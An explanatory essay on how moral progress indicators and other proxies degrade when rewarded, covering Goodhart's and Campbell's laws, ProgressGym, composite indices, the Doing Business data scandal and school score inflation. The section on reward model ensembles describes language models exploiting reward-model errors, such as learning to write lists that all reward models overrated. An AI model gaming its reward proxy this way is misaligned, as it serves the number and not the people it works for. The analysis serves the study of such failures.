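# Safeguards for Using Moral Progress Indicators as Evidence Without Making Them Targets

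## Moral progress indicators and what happens when they are rewarded

A moral progress indicator is a measurable quantity that people take as evidence that moral beliefs, conduct or institutions have improved. Examples include the prevalence of forced labour, murder rates, the number of democracies in which women vote on equal terms with men, and the share of survey respondents who think society should accept homosexuality. Each is a proxy for moral progress, which is much harder to measure, and is useful as long as the two remain correlated.

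A moral progress indicator is fairly harmless when people only read it, but it becomes a target when somebody stands to gain from its value, such as a minister who wants to win an election, a charity that needs its grant renewed, or an AI system whose training favours whatever scores well. People then choose actions, and training algorithms select behaviour, for their effect on the number. The more strongly they do this, the greater the optimization pressure. Indicators under this pressure tend to become worse measures of what they stood for, and a safeguard is any arrangement meant to prevent that.

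### What the indicators stand for

Philosophers use the term "moral progress" in a broad and a narrow sense. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the recent literature, describes the broad conception as counting any morally desirable change, from a father learning to be more patient with his children to a worldwide fall in murders. Narrow conceptions exclude some desirable changes. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose version frames most of the current debate, count only improvements that people bring about by exercising or improving their moral powers, so a tyrant's death from cancer would not count, however welcome it is. Both conceptions are comparative. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, takes moral progress to mean that things are better than they were, though they may still be bad.

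Moral improvement can also occur in beliefs, conduct or institutions. Beliefs improve when people stop treating sex or ethnicity as a reason to give someone a lower moral status, or when they acquire a concept they lacked, such as sexual harassment. Conduct improves when people treat one another better, whatever they believe. Institutions improve when laws and customs do, as with abolition and women's suffrage. The three affect one another but need not improve together, and an indicator usually measures only one of them. For instance, European murder rates have fallen sharply since about 1450. Buchanan and Powell, as reported by Sauer and colleagues, attribute this to early modern states becoming better at keeping the peace, not to people becoming less inclined to kill each other. If they are right, the fall in murder rates doesn't show that moral beliefs improved.

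An indicator also depends on whose moral standard it uses. The World Values Survey tracks "emancipative values", roughly support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance of how others live. Support for them has risen in nearly every surveyed country over forty years, but according to the Blog of the APA, the average in Sweden is still three times the average in Nigeria. In a 2020 Pew survey, 94% of Swedish respondents and 7% of Nigerian respondents said that society should accept homosexuality. One response is to claim progress only relative to particular cultures. Another is to argue that one side is mistaken and explain how it came to be so. Both are ethical arguments that no safeguard can settle, since a safeguard can at most keep an indicator tied to what its users chose it to represent.

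### Population welfare as a stand-in

In *A Working Definition of Moral Progress*, Evans (2017) observes that almost everyone accepts the same textbook cases of moral progress (the outlawing of slavery, the beginning of women's suffrage, the defeat of Nazism), but that people disagree deeply about what makes them progress. To get around this disagreement, he suggests that philosophers look for a "proxy property" that reliably tracks moral progress without being the same thing, and he identifies it with the newer empirical measures of population welfare. People from different moral traditions could then agree on the indicator, each for their own reasons, and leave the definition open.

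An obvious objection is that welfare can rise without any moral change. Sauer and colleagues cite material prosperity, which owes much to markets, and life expectancy, which owes much to markets and medicine. On a narrow conception of moral progress, these are false positives. Evans could reasonably reply that he claims only that welfare tracks progress, which can be true despite some false positives. That reply seems good enough for someone who only reads the figure.

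Average welfare is much weaker evidence of moral progress once a government earns credit for raising it. The government will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not be a moral one. For example, it might move a forest community off its land to open a gold mine. Average welfare may well go up, but a way of life that existed nowhere else would be lost. Sauer and colleagues prefer a conception of progress with many dimensions partly because they think a fixation on one morally important thing makes people overlook the others. They are arguing against single criteria in general, not against Evans, who uses welfare as a proxy for progress rather than a criterion. But their argument also applies to a proxy once someone starts to optimize it.

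### A count that can rise for two reasons

An indicator can mislead even when no one is rewarded for improving it. For example, recorded hate crimes may rise because people are committing more of them, which would be moral regress, or because victims are reporting more of them to a police force that has learned to recognise them, which is quite plausibly progress.

The recorded count of hate crimes is $R = N \times p$, where $N$ is the number committed and $p$ is the share that gets recorded. Suppose a city has 1,000 offences in one year and records 20% of them, then a few years later has 800 and records 40%. The recorded count rises by 60%, from 200 to 320, even though offences fell by a fifth and nobody manipulated the figures. More years of the same data would not help, because we cannot work out $N$ and $p$ from $R$ alone. We would also need information from outside the police records.

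This ambiguity is worse for moral indicators than for most others, because noticing wrongs is itself one kind of moral progress. Before people had the concept of sexual harassment, the recorded number of cases was zero. When a society acquires the concept, teaches it and sets up a complaints procedure, the count will rise for years. If an official's bonus depends on a low count, the easiest way to reduce the count is to lower $p$.

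### Campbell, Goodhart and four ways for a proxy to fail

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law both describe what happens when indicators are rewarded. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the activities that people wanted to keep track of. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, held that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both and adds that Campbell arguably came first. The most quoted version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

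Campbell's formulation covers more than Goodhart's because it predicts damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. His examples included school test scores, crime figures and Soviet factories. When planners judged output by weight, a nail factory made its largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of items, the factory made its smallest. The statistics were accurate in both cases, but the factory wasn't making the nails the country needed.

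Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that usually go by the one name of Goodhart's law:

- Regressional: picking the cases with the highest scores also picks the cases in which measurement error happened to run upwards.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values moves the system into conditions where the relationship that people had observed no longer holds.
- Causal: whoever acts on the measure changes the causal link between it and the goal, as a teacher does by simply altering the grades.
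- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The regressional case is the mildest and also the only one that nobody can avoid. Write the measure as $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the true quantity and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent, then the expected true value behind a score of $m$ is

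$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m .$$

If the error in $M$ varies as much across countries as $G$ itself, a country that scores two points above average has an expected $G$ only one point above average. A higher score still goes with a higher expected $G$, so selecting on $M$ helps, but by less than the difference in scores. Under the other three mechanisms, $M$ can keep rising while $G$ stays flat or falls, which is why safeguards are worth the effort.

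Which failures can occur also depends on what produces the pressure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, regressional and extremal failures need only selection, which means choosing among states of affairs by their score. Causal failure needs an intervention in the system, and adversarial failure needs a second party.

### ProgressGym

The indicators so far describe societies. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a group at Peking University and Cornell, built one for AI systems in *ProgressGym*. They were worried about value lock-in. Language models learn from text and human ratings that contain present-day moral blind spots, and they might entrench those blind spots by influencing millions of users. *ProgressGym* proposed that models should learn how human values change over time and help the change along, or at least not obstruct it. To test algorithms for this, the group needed a number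 that goes up when moral progress happens.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of historical text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two of Meta's Llama 3 language models on that century's writing, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Each model serves as a simulated person of its time and answers a questionnaire of 5,104 items, expanded from 1,868 questions in existing collections on moral dilemmas, moral attitudes and worldviews. For every item, the researchers estimate how likely the model is to give a particular answer across several wordings. They then add up the results into 19 dimensions covering basic and social morality, values and worldviews. This gives a list of 19 numbers, written $\phi$, that represents the model's values.

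The most ambitious of their three tests, PG-Coevolve, simulates humans and an AI influencing each other. At each step, which stands for a century, the AI trains on the current century's preferences. The simulated human model trains first on the output of the next century's historical model, which plays the part of history's own momentum, and then on the output of the AI. The score, which Qiu and colleagues call a "measure of progress", rests on comparisons between lists of values. Let $h_t$ be the simulated human after step $t$, let $r_k$ be the model trained on the real texts of century $k$, and let $c_{t,k}$ be the similarity between $\phi(h_t)$ and $\phi(r_k)$ (the implementation uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way). Then

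$$U = \sum_{t} \sum_{m} \Bigl( \max_{k \ge m} c_{t,k} \Bigr) .$$

At every step, the formula compares the simulated human with all nine centuries. Then, for each century $m$, it takes the best match found in that century or any later one, and adds up all these best matches.

The effect of the maximum is easiest to see with three centuries. Suppose the simulated human has similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 to the first, second and third. The best match is 0.9 from the first century onwards, 0.7 from the second onwards and 0.7 from the third, for a total of 2.3. Reversing the order gives the latest century the 0.9, so all three terms become 0.9 and the total rises to 2.7. The three similarities are the same as before, but the score is higher because the century the human most resembles comes later.

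$U$ is a proxy because it assumes that later values are better. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", without prior assumptions about the direction of progress. The formula does not contain a list of approved opinions, but it does depend on the order in which values appeared. If one century had been more tolerant of cruelty than the century before, an AI that helped people become more tolerant of it would have gained points. This possibility is not far-fetched, since philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre have argued that Western morality has declined in important respects.

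The formula would also give the maximum score at every step to a simulated human who jumped from the thirteenth century straight to twenty-first-century values and stayed there, and it would deduct points from one whose values were better than ours. This may be acceptable for a benchmark that replays history, since it can only mark answers against what happened. But if the formula were used as a standing definition of progress, it would reward the lock-in that the project set out to prevent.

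The score also relies on proxies for moral values. One sample question is how the respondent would interpret a new discovery about the origin of the universe, with answers ranging from evidence of divine purpose to a mechanical universe driven by chance. A shift between these answers can move the score, though it is hard to see why that should count as moral improvement. The texts are overwhelmingly in English, and the mix of sources changes from century to century, so some of the apparent drift in values may reflect changes in what libraries kept. Qiu and colleagues concede that their historical models reflect the value trends of their periods only to a limited extent.

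A more general objection concerns the questionnaires. Part of ProgressGym's material comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological instrument that records which concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty and so on) a respondent finds morally relevant. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tools of this kind measure which values a respondent endorses, not the ability to apply moral norms. They formally distinguish predicting the spread of judgements a population would give on a question from producing a judgement together with a valid derivation from the principles of some moral theory. A model can succeed at either task while failing at the other. A utilitarian and a Kantian both care about harm but will still disagree about whether to use one person as a means of sparing several others. *Position* also cites earlier work by Nunes and colleagues, who found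 that language models answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires, but that the values the models endorsed in the abstract conflicted with their verdicts on concrete violations. A model's score on the value dimensions could therefore rise without any improvement in how it would handle an actual case.

The best algorithm scored 38.96 on PG-Coevolve, where Qiu and colleagues give the full score as 45. (Nine steps with nine terms each would allow 81, so the implementation presumably sums over fewer.) The result is probably less impressive than it sounds, because the models of all nine centuries closely resemble each other on the moral foundations dimensions, and an algorithm can presumably get much of the score without helping anyone. Two of the six combinations tested produced no score because the training had wrecked the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues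 call the results exploratory, which seems right.

### Three uses of the same number

How much these flaws matter depends on how someone uses the score, and ProgressGym allows all three relevant uses.

The first use is as evidence. One can give the questionnaire to a model and record its 19 numbers. Qiu and colleagues did this with a standard Llama model, which they compared with their historical models. The numbers can still be wrong or ambiguous, as the hate crime count can, but because nothing depends on the outcome, there is no particular reason for the errors to favour a good result.

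The indicator can also serve as a filter. A developer might train a dozen models without regard to it and then release the one that scores highest. Even then, the winner's score overstates its quality. Suppose the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top scorer among ten will score about 1.5 points above its true quality, and the top scorer among a hundred about 2.5 points above. Using the filter for several rounds also changes the candidates, since people notice what wins. Qiu and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for new algorithms, and anyone who submits to a leaderboard repeatedly has a reason to build for the score.

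Using the indicator as a training target puts much more pressure on it. The indicator, or a model that predicts it, becomes part of the reward, and each of many thousands of updates shifts the AI system towards whatever raises it. Training may make the system very different from any model on which someone checked that the score was meaningful, which is the extremal failure. It will also reinforce the questionnaire's flaws as readily as its strengths. The baseline algorithms in ProgressGym did not train on $U$. They learned from the preferences of the simulated humans, and $U$ was used to grade the outcome, although the preference questions and the grading questions came from the same published collection, which makes the grade less independent than one would like. But Qiu and colleagues note in their appendix that a well-defined utility like $U$ is a natural target for reinforcement learning,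 and they also warn there against overoptimizing "a single, flawed metric of progress".

Their suggested remedy is to combine several robust metrics. Other proposals are to test the system with measures it never encountered in training, limit how hard it pursues the indicator, have an independent body do the measuring, or have people decide what it means when indicators disagree. Each safeguard raises three questions. The first is whether the measure still tracks what it stood for once there is pressure to improve it. The second is whether, if it stops doing so, someone who can act on the problem will be able to see it, or the number will keep looking good. The third is how much performance a government or developer gives up, how much effort the safeguard takes to run, and how long it delays anyone from relying on the result.

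## Measuring many things at once

The obvious way to protect an indicator is to stop relying on it alone. Qiu and colleagues suggested this for ProgressGym. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends it for AI systems generally, advising people to use a "slate" of many metrics and avoid reducing them to a single score. A set of different indicators of the same thing, read together, is also called a basket.

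### Why several indicators are harder to fake than one

A minister can look good on one indicator with a single trick, but looking good on ten will probably take several, and some of them will work against each other. A trick that moves only one indicator also tends to be easy to detect, because that indicator improves while others that normally move with it don't change.

Something like this happened in English emergency departments in the 2000s, after the government set targets for waiting times. According to the official numbers, hospitals saw 90% of patients in less than four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients reported waiting less than four hours. Thomas and Uminsky, citing a study by Bevan and Hood, write that hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency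 room. The patient survey revealed the gap in waiting times, and a count of cancelled operations would have revealed part of the harm.

The law firm Clifford Chance applied the same idea to bonuses. It used to base them on billable hours alone, then switched to seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and integrity. Andrew Likierman, whom Thomas and Uminsky quote, argues that with diverse metrics "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". This is plausible, but the example shows only that a firm acted on the idea. If the same partners judge a lawyer's mentoring, service and integrity, though, a lawyer who is good at impressing them can raise all these scores together.

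### Composite indices and dashboards

A basket of indicators can be reported as a composite index or a dashboard. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, defines a composite index as a mathematical aggregation of several dimensions into a single number. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them.

The best-known argument against combining measures into a single total comes from a commission that the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi led in 2008 and 2009. It used the example of a driver, who needs to know both her speed and how much fuel is left, and could learn neither from a meter that added the two together. The chairs of a follow-up group at the OECD later repeated that no single metric will ever be a good measure of a country's health, and that policy needs a dashboard of indicators.

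The International Panel on Social Progress, a large group of social scientists and philosophers, has a more detailed version of this proposal. Its chapter on values, *Social Progress... A Compass*, by Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues, recommends a separate "report card" for each value or principle. A card for esteem, for example, would list several indicators down the side and years or countries across the top, with a summary evaluation at the bottom that people reach by discussion. The chapter objects mostly to how people build and use weighted totals. Readers look only at the final score, and designers choose indicators that are easy to quantify, then weight them equally without a good argument.

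Combining several indicators into one score also hides the warning signs that make it useful to track more than one. Suppose someone manipulates one of five indicators so that it rises by 20 points, while the other four fall by 4 points each. The average rises by 0.8. A dashboard showing each indicator separately would have revealed the four declines and made the large rise in the fifth look suspicious.

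People find dashboards hard to use. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes one with 31 indicators, but acknowledges that when some improve and others deteriorate, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. It also acknowledges that earlier alternatives to GDP have had limited political traction, partly because a single, simple figure is so appealing. The group therefore wanted a few headline totals as well, but its members could not agree on which.

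IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), a later paper from the panel that proposed the report cards, recommends instead starting with a theory-based total and breaking it down into dashboards. It warns that people who assemble a dashboard without a theory of what it is for will end up combining its parts by convention. Starting with a theory reasonably answers the complaint about arbitrary weights, but it helps less against gaming, because people can still target a single total even if the theory behind it is good.

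For an AI system, the choice between a dashboard and a composite index depends on how the indicators will be used. A developer can read a dashboard, and can even use one to choose between finished models. Reinforcement learning normally needs a single score for each answer, so indicators used in training have to be combined into a composite index, even if the developer didn't want one.

### What the formula rewards

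The formula for combining components determines which improvements raise the total most. A country might score 0.9 on one component and 0.3 on another, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root.

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Strong component rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.65 (+0.05) | 0.55 (+0.03) |
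| Weak component rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.65 (+0.05) | 0.60 (+0.08) |

The government gains equally from raising either component under the arithmetic mean, so it will raise whichever is cheaper. Under the geometric mean, it gains almost three times as much from raising the weak one.

The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) averaged them arithmetically from 1990 until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) explains that the switch was meant to make it harder for a high achievement in one dimension to offset a low achievement in another. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean, and work through Benin as an example. Benin has 0.628 for health,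 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives a geometric mean of 0.515. Raising education by 0.1 would add about 0.040 to the total, while raising health by 0.1 would add about 0.026.

Within the education component, however, the index still takes an arithmetic mean of the schooling today's children can expect and the schooling adults have had. UNDP argues that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school, and that a geometric mean would penalise them for the past. That seems fair, and it shows that the right formula depends on why a component is low.

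The new formula also had critics. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa* defended the change by arguing that people should judge a method by its principles and not by whether they like its results. In reply, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) held the data constant and found that the geometric mean alone sharply lowered the scores of many sub-Saharan African countries. The formula is meant to lower the scores of unbalanced countries, so this does not show that it is wrong. But a government could lose a good part of its score without anyone in the country being worse off.

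A geometric mean does very little to prevent gaming. It gives the same extra credit for a fake improvement in a weak component as for a real one, so a government with a bad record on, say, forced labour has more to gain from falsifying those figures.

### Errors that indicators share

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose each of $k$ indicators equals the true quantity $G$ plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two indicators have correlation $\rho$. The error variance of their average is

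$$\frac{1}{k^2}\bigl[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\bigr] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

Ten indicators with independent errors leave 10% of the original error variance, but at $\rho = 0.5$ they leave 55%, and even a thousand would leave slightly more than half. Two indicators whose errors correlate at only 0.1 also leave 55%. Someone designing a basket should therefore spend more effort on finding indicators whose errors have different causes than on finding many indicators.

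In the earlier example, a country two points above average on one noisy indicator had an expected true value only one point above. If it is two points above average on ten indicators with independent errors, the expected true value is about 1.8 points above. If the errors are correlated at $\rho = 0.5$, it is about 1.3 points above.

Deliberate gaming is worse than this, because the formula treats errors as accidents. Split each indicator's error into a part $C$ that all the indicators share and a part $e_i$ of its own, so that $M_i = G + C + e_i$. Averaging shrinks the individual parts and leaves $C$ as it was. Anyone who can choose where to push will push on $C$, since that raises every indicator for the price of one. And comparing the indicators will not expose it, because

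$$M_i - M_j = e_i - e_j .$$

Both $G$ and $C$ have dropped out, so a rise in the shared error looks the same as a rise in what people care about. Analysts also cannot safely estimate $\rho$ from the years before a reward existed, because the reward gives people a reason to find the errors the indicators share.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index was a large basket of indicators under heavy pressure. Its last edition used about forty indicators to score 190 economies on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting a construction permit and paying taxes. Each economy received one overall score, the equally weighted average of its ten topic scores, and one rank.

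Governments tried to climb the ranking. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to take Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years, and because the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, reforms in those two cities counted whatever happened in the rest of the country. Some of this was what the Bank had hoped for, since a faster business registry is useful even if the minister wanted it for the ranking. Critics thought the index did more harm than good. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) argues that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and social and environmental safeguards. The institute had campaigned against the report for years, but the incentive was certainly there, because the index counted the costs of regulation to firms and gave little credit for what regulation protected.

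The World Bank ended the index because of changes to its data. Bank staff reported irregularities in June 2020 that concerned China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank paused the next edition, ordered reviews and audits, and closed the report in September 2021 (World Bank 2021). Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021) gives China's published rank in the 2018 edition as 78th, about the same as the year before. After the Bank corrected the data, China ranked 85th. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that two distinct types of pressure from within the Bank appeared to lie behind the changes to China's data, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) says that insiders, themselves under pressure from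 national governments, pressured the researchers who compiled the index.

Having about forty indicators gave no protection here because one team handled all of them. Anyone who could influence that team did not have to manipulate each indicator separately, and could pick the few changes needed to maintain a country's rank.

The World Bank's successor to Doing Business, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It publishes scores for three pillars (the regulations, the public services behind them, and how efficiently firms can operate in practice) and for ten topics, but no overall ranking of countries. It also surveys firms directly, whereas Doing Business relied mainly on lawyers, accountants and other experts who described a standard hypothetical company. The firm surveys are probably the more valuable change, because improving laws on paper does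 not by itself change what firms report. Dropping the ranking helps less than it seems to, because journalists can still rank countries by averaging the three pillar scores.

### What the basket leaves out

Even a basket of perfectly accurate indicators can do damage to whatever it omits. The standard analysis is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, someone divides effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In the simplest case there are two tasks, and the worker chooses efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximise

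$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - c(t_1 + t_2),$$

where the $\alpha$s are the rewards per unit of effort and $c$ is the personal cost of total effort. An hour costs the worker the same on either task, so all the hours go to the task with the higher reward. If nobody can measure the second task, $\alpha_2$ is zero, and any positive reward for the first task reduces effort on the second to nothing.

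The employer's best choice may then be a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because they prefer a certain amount of work to idleness, and that they are willing to divide this work between both tasks. In their example, tying teachers' pay to test scores gives them a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which standard tests don't capture well.

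The result holds only when tasks compete for the same effort. Where one task helps the other, a reward for the first can benefit both. But governments have limited budgets and ministers have limited time, so tasks usually compete. Adding an indicator to the basket protects only what that indicator measures. If people trust the larger basket more and attach bigger rewards to it, whatever is still left out may end up worse off than before.

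### Ensembles of reward models

AI researchers have tested baskets of measures more directly than anyone has tested baskets of social indicators. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model is a proxy for those preferences, and under enough optimization the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An ensemble is a basket of reward models.

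Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed to know the true quality of the answers, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then combined the smaller models' scores. One rule gave each answer the lowest score that any member gave it. Another took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

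$$R = \bar{r} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

Both rules treat disagreement between the members as a sign that the language model may have found a mistake in one of them. When the language model generated many answers and only the highest-scoring one was kept, the rules nearly eliminated the fall in true quality that a single reward model produced, and improved the outcome by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules always reduced this fall, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it without reducing performance.

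These results are encouraging, but the experiment made things easier for the ensemble than reality would. The gold model was correct by definition, so the raters had no systematic bias for all the reward models to inherit. (The researchers also tried corrupting a quarter of the labels, but at random.)

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied the sources of the members' errors. Reward models that performed equally well on familiar data gave quite different scores once a language model had trained against one of them. Ensembles beat single reward models, and they worked better when their members had separate pretraining (the long first phase of learning from text) than when they differed only in the final training on human preferences. But some exploits survived in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake. For instance, they all overrated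 answers formatted as lists, so the language model learned to write lists. This is the shared error $C$ from the formula above, and it was exploited even though nobody had set out to cheat the system.

Using five reward models means training five models and running all of them on every answer, which is practical if they are small. Pretraining all five separately would take far more compute. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that averages the internal weights of several reward models into one network, so that scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single model. A language model trained this way won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model. However, the averaging works only if the reward models share their pretraining, so this method gives up the diversity in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

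ProgressGym's 19 value dimensions are a doubtful set of measures because they all come from one questionnaire, and a model that learned to give whatever answers sound most modern could raise many of them at once. A better set for a model's morals might include the questionnaire, the model's verdicts on concrete cases, its ability to derive those verdicts from stated principles, its conduct in tasks that do not look like moral tests, and its effects on users over some months. This set would lose most of its advantage if a single language model graded all five measures.

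### Five moral indicators and who weights them

Now take a country that wants to measure its moral progress with five indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100 with higher scores for better results:

- the prevalence of forced labour, from a household survey
- the share of women who report violence by a partner in the past year
- the share of people who report discrimination or harassment in the past year
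- the homicide rate
- the legal equality of women

The dashboard of the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP includes the indicators for partner violence, discrimination and homicide. Three of the five indicators in this basket depend on people telling an interviewer about something painful, even though the basket looks varied. If the errors in those three correlate at 0.6 and the other errors are independent, the average of all five has 34% of the error variance of a single indicator, compared with 20% if all five errors were independent.

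A government that wanted a better score could make complaining shameful or dangerous. If the three survey indicators each rose by 10 points as a result, the average would rise by 6, though nobody would be any safer. A dashboard might not help, because it would show three different wrongs declining together, which looks like broad progress. All three indicators could also get worse only because more people had begun to speak up, as can happen with recorded hate crimes. Replacing one survey with hospital records of injuries would make both cases easier to spot, since those records depend less on what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

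The basket also has nothing on prisoners, animals or foreigners. A country could reduce forced labour at home by importing the same goods from places that use it. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP notes that no indicators yet give a comprehensive view of such effects across borders, and that torture and extrajudicial killings "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". Several indicators on its dashboard arrive two to four years late on average, and some depend on surveys that many countries do not run regularly.

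Combining the indicators into a total also requires someone to choose weights. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes several ways to do this. Designers can set equal weights, consult experts or the public, or estimate how much people value each dimension. Statisticians can also derive the weights from the data, for example with principal components, which favours indicators that move together. Using principal components would be a mistake for this basket, because shared error is part of the reason the three surveys move together, and the method would give them more weight for it.

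Giving the components of an index equal weight is still a moral judgement. In the Human Development Index, a year of extra life expectancy in Benin offsets a loss of about $320 in annual income per head. In a country with an income of $60,000 per head and a life expectancy of 82, it offsets a loss of about $5,800. The formula therefore values a year of life eighteen times as much in the richer country as in Benin. Probably nobody at UNDP believes this, but a government that maximised the index would act on it.

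One alternative is to let readers choose the weights, as the OECD does on the website for its Better Life Index, which Richardson and colleagues call a creative solution. A government also cannot aim at a total that differs from reader to reader. This approach stops working once money or approval depends on the result, because everyone then has to use the same weights. For national indices, Richardson and colleagues want the final evaluation to come from informed and democratic deliberation, while the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP suggests that a scientific committee develop the headline totals. For an AI system, the developer usually chooses the weights and has an incentive to favor the indicators on which its own model already does well.

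## Testing with questions nobody could prepare for

A measure from outside a basket might reveal the shared error that comparisons within the basket miss. Take a rewarded indicator $M_i = G + C + e_i$, as before, with $C$ as the shared error, and suppose there is also a measure $A = G + e_A$ that nobody had a reason or an opportunity to influence. Then

$$M_i - A = C + e_i - e_A .$$

The true quantity drops out, but the shared error remains. If the rewarded indicators rise much faster than $A$, then $C$ has probably grown.

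Education researchers have been making this comparison for more than thirty years. They use the term score inflation for test scores that rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, and they look for it with an audit test, a second test with low stakes. AI developers do something similar when they keep a measure out of training. Schools provide the most detailed evidence because the same pupils can sit both tests.

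### How scores rise faster than learning

A maths test can ask about only a small part of what pupils should know. This is fine as long as their answers are a good guide to the rest. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two kinds of preparation, apart from cheating, that make the answers a worse guide.

One is reallocation, which means moving teaching time towards the content that the test covers. Koretz and Béguin call the effect of a skill on the score its test weight. If the score $\zeta$ depends on performance $\pi_i$ on each skill, the test weight is

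$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i} .$$

Each skill also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion people want to draw. People rarely state these weights precisely, but if we treat them as numbers $w_i$, and both the score and the subject as weighted sums, then inflation is

$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta\pi_i .$$

Suppose arithmetic and geometry matter equally, but the test covers only arithmetic. A teacher moves some lessons from geometry to arithmetic, and her pupils gain 10 points in arithmetic and lose 6 in geometry. The test score rises by 10 points while their knowledge of the whole subject rises by 2, so 8 of the 10 points are inflation, even though the pupils really did get better at arithmetic.

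The other kind is coaching, which exploits details of the test that don't matter to the conclusions people draw from the scores. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually had whole-number answers, so the book told pupils to look for triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who follows this advice can answer those questions correctly and still not know how to find the third side when the two short sides are 2 and 3. Coaching can therefore make even the score for a single topic misleading.

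Some teachers also cheat. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) linked score manipulation on New York's Regents exams to the exams' design and to letting schools mark their own pupils. Reallocation and coaching are harder to police because a teacher can do both openly and may sincerely consider them good teaching.

### A district that changed its test

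The first empirical study of score inflation, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), used a change of test in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The researchers do not name the district or its tests because the district took part on condition of confidentiality. Until 1986 the district gave third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. In 1987 it switched to a similar one, Test B.

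The district reported results as grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and each tenth is one month of school. In the median school, the maths score fell from 4.25 on the old test to 3.7 in the first year of the new one, a drop of about half a school year. By 1990 it had recovered to 4.3. Someone who saw only these figures might think the schools had lost half a year of learning and then regained it.

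In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 of the district's schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level on the same test. The publisher's norms for the old test were out of date and so too easy. On newer norms the score was 3.7, six months below what the district was reporting from Test B. The schools had also scored 3.7 on Test B before they got used to it. The two scales are not really interchangeable, but the figures are consistent with maths having barely improved in those years.

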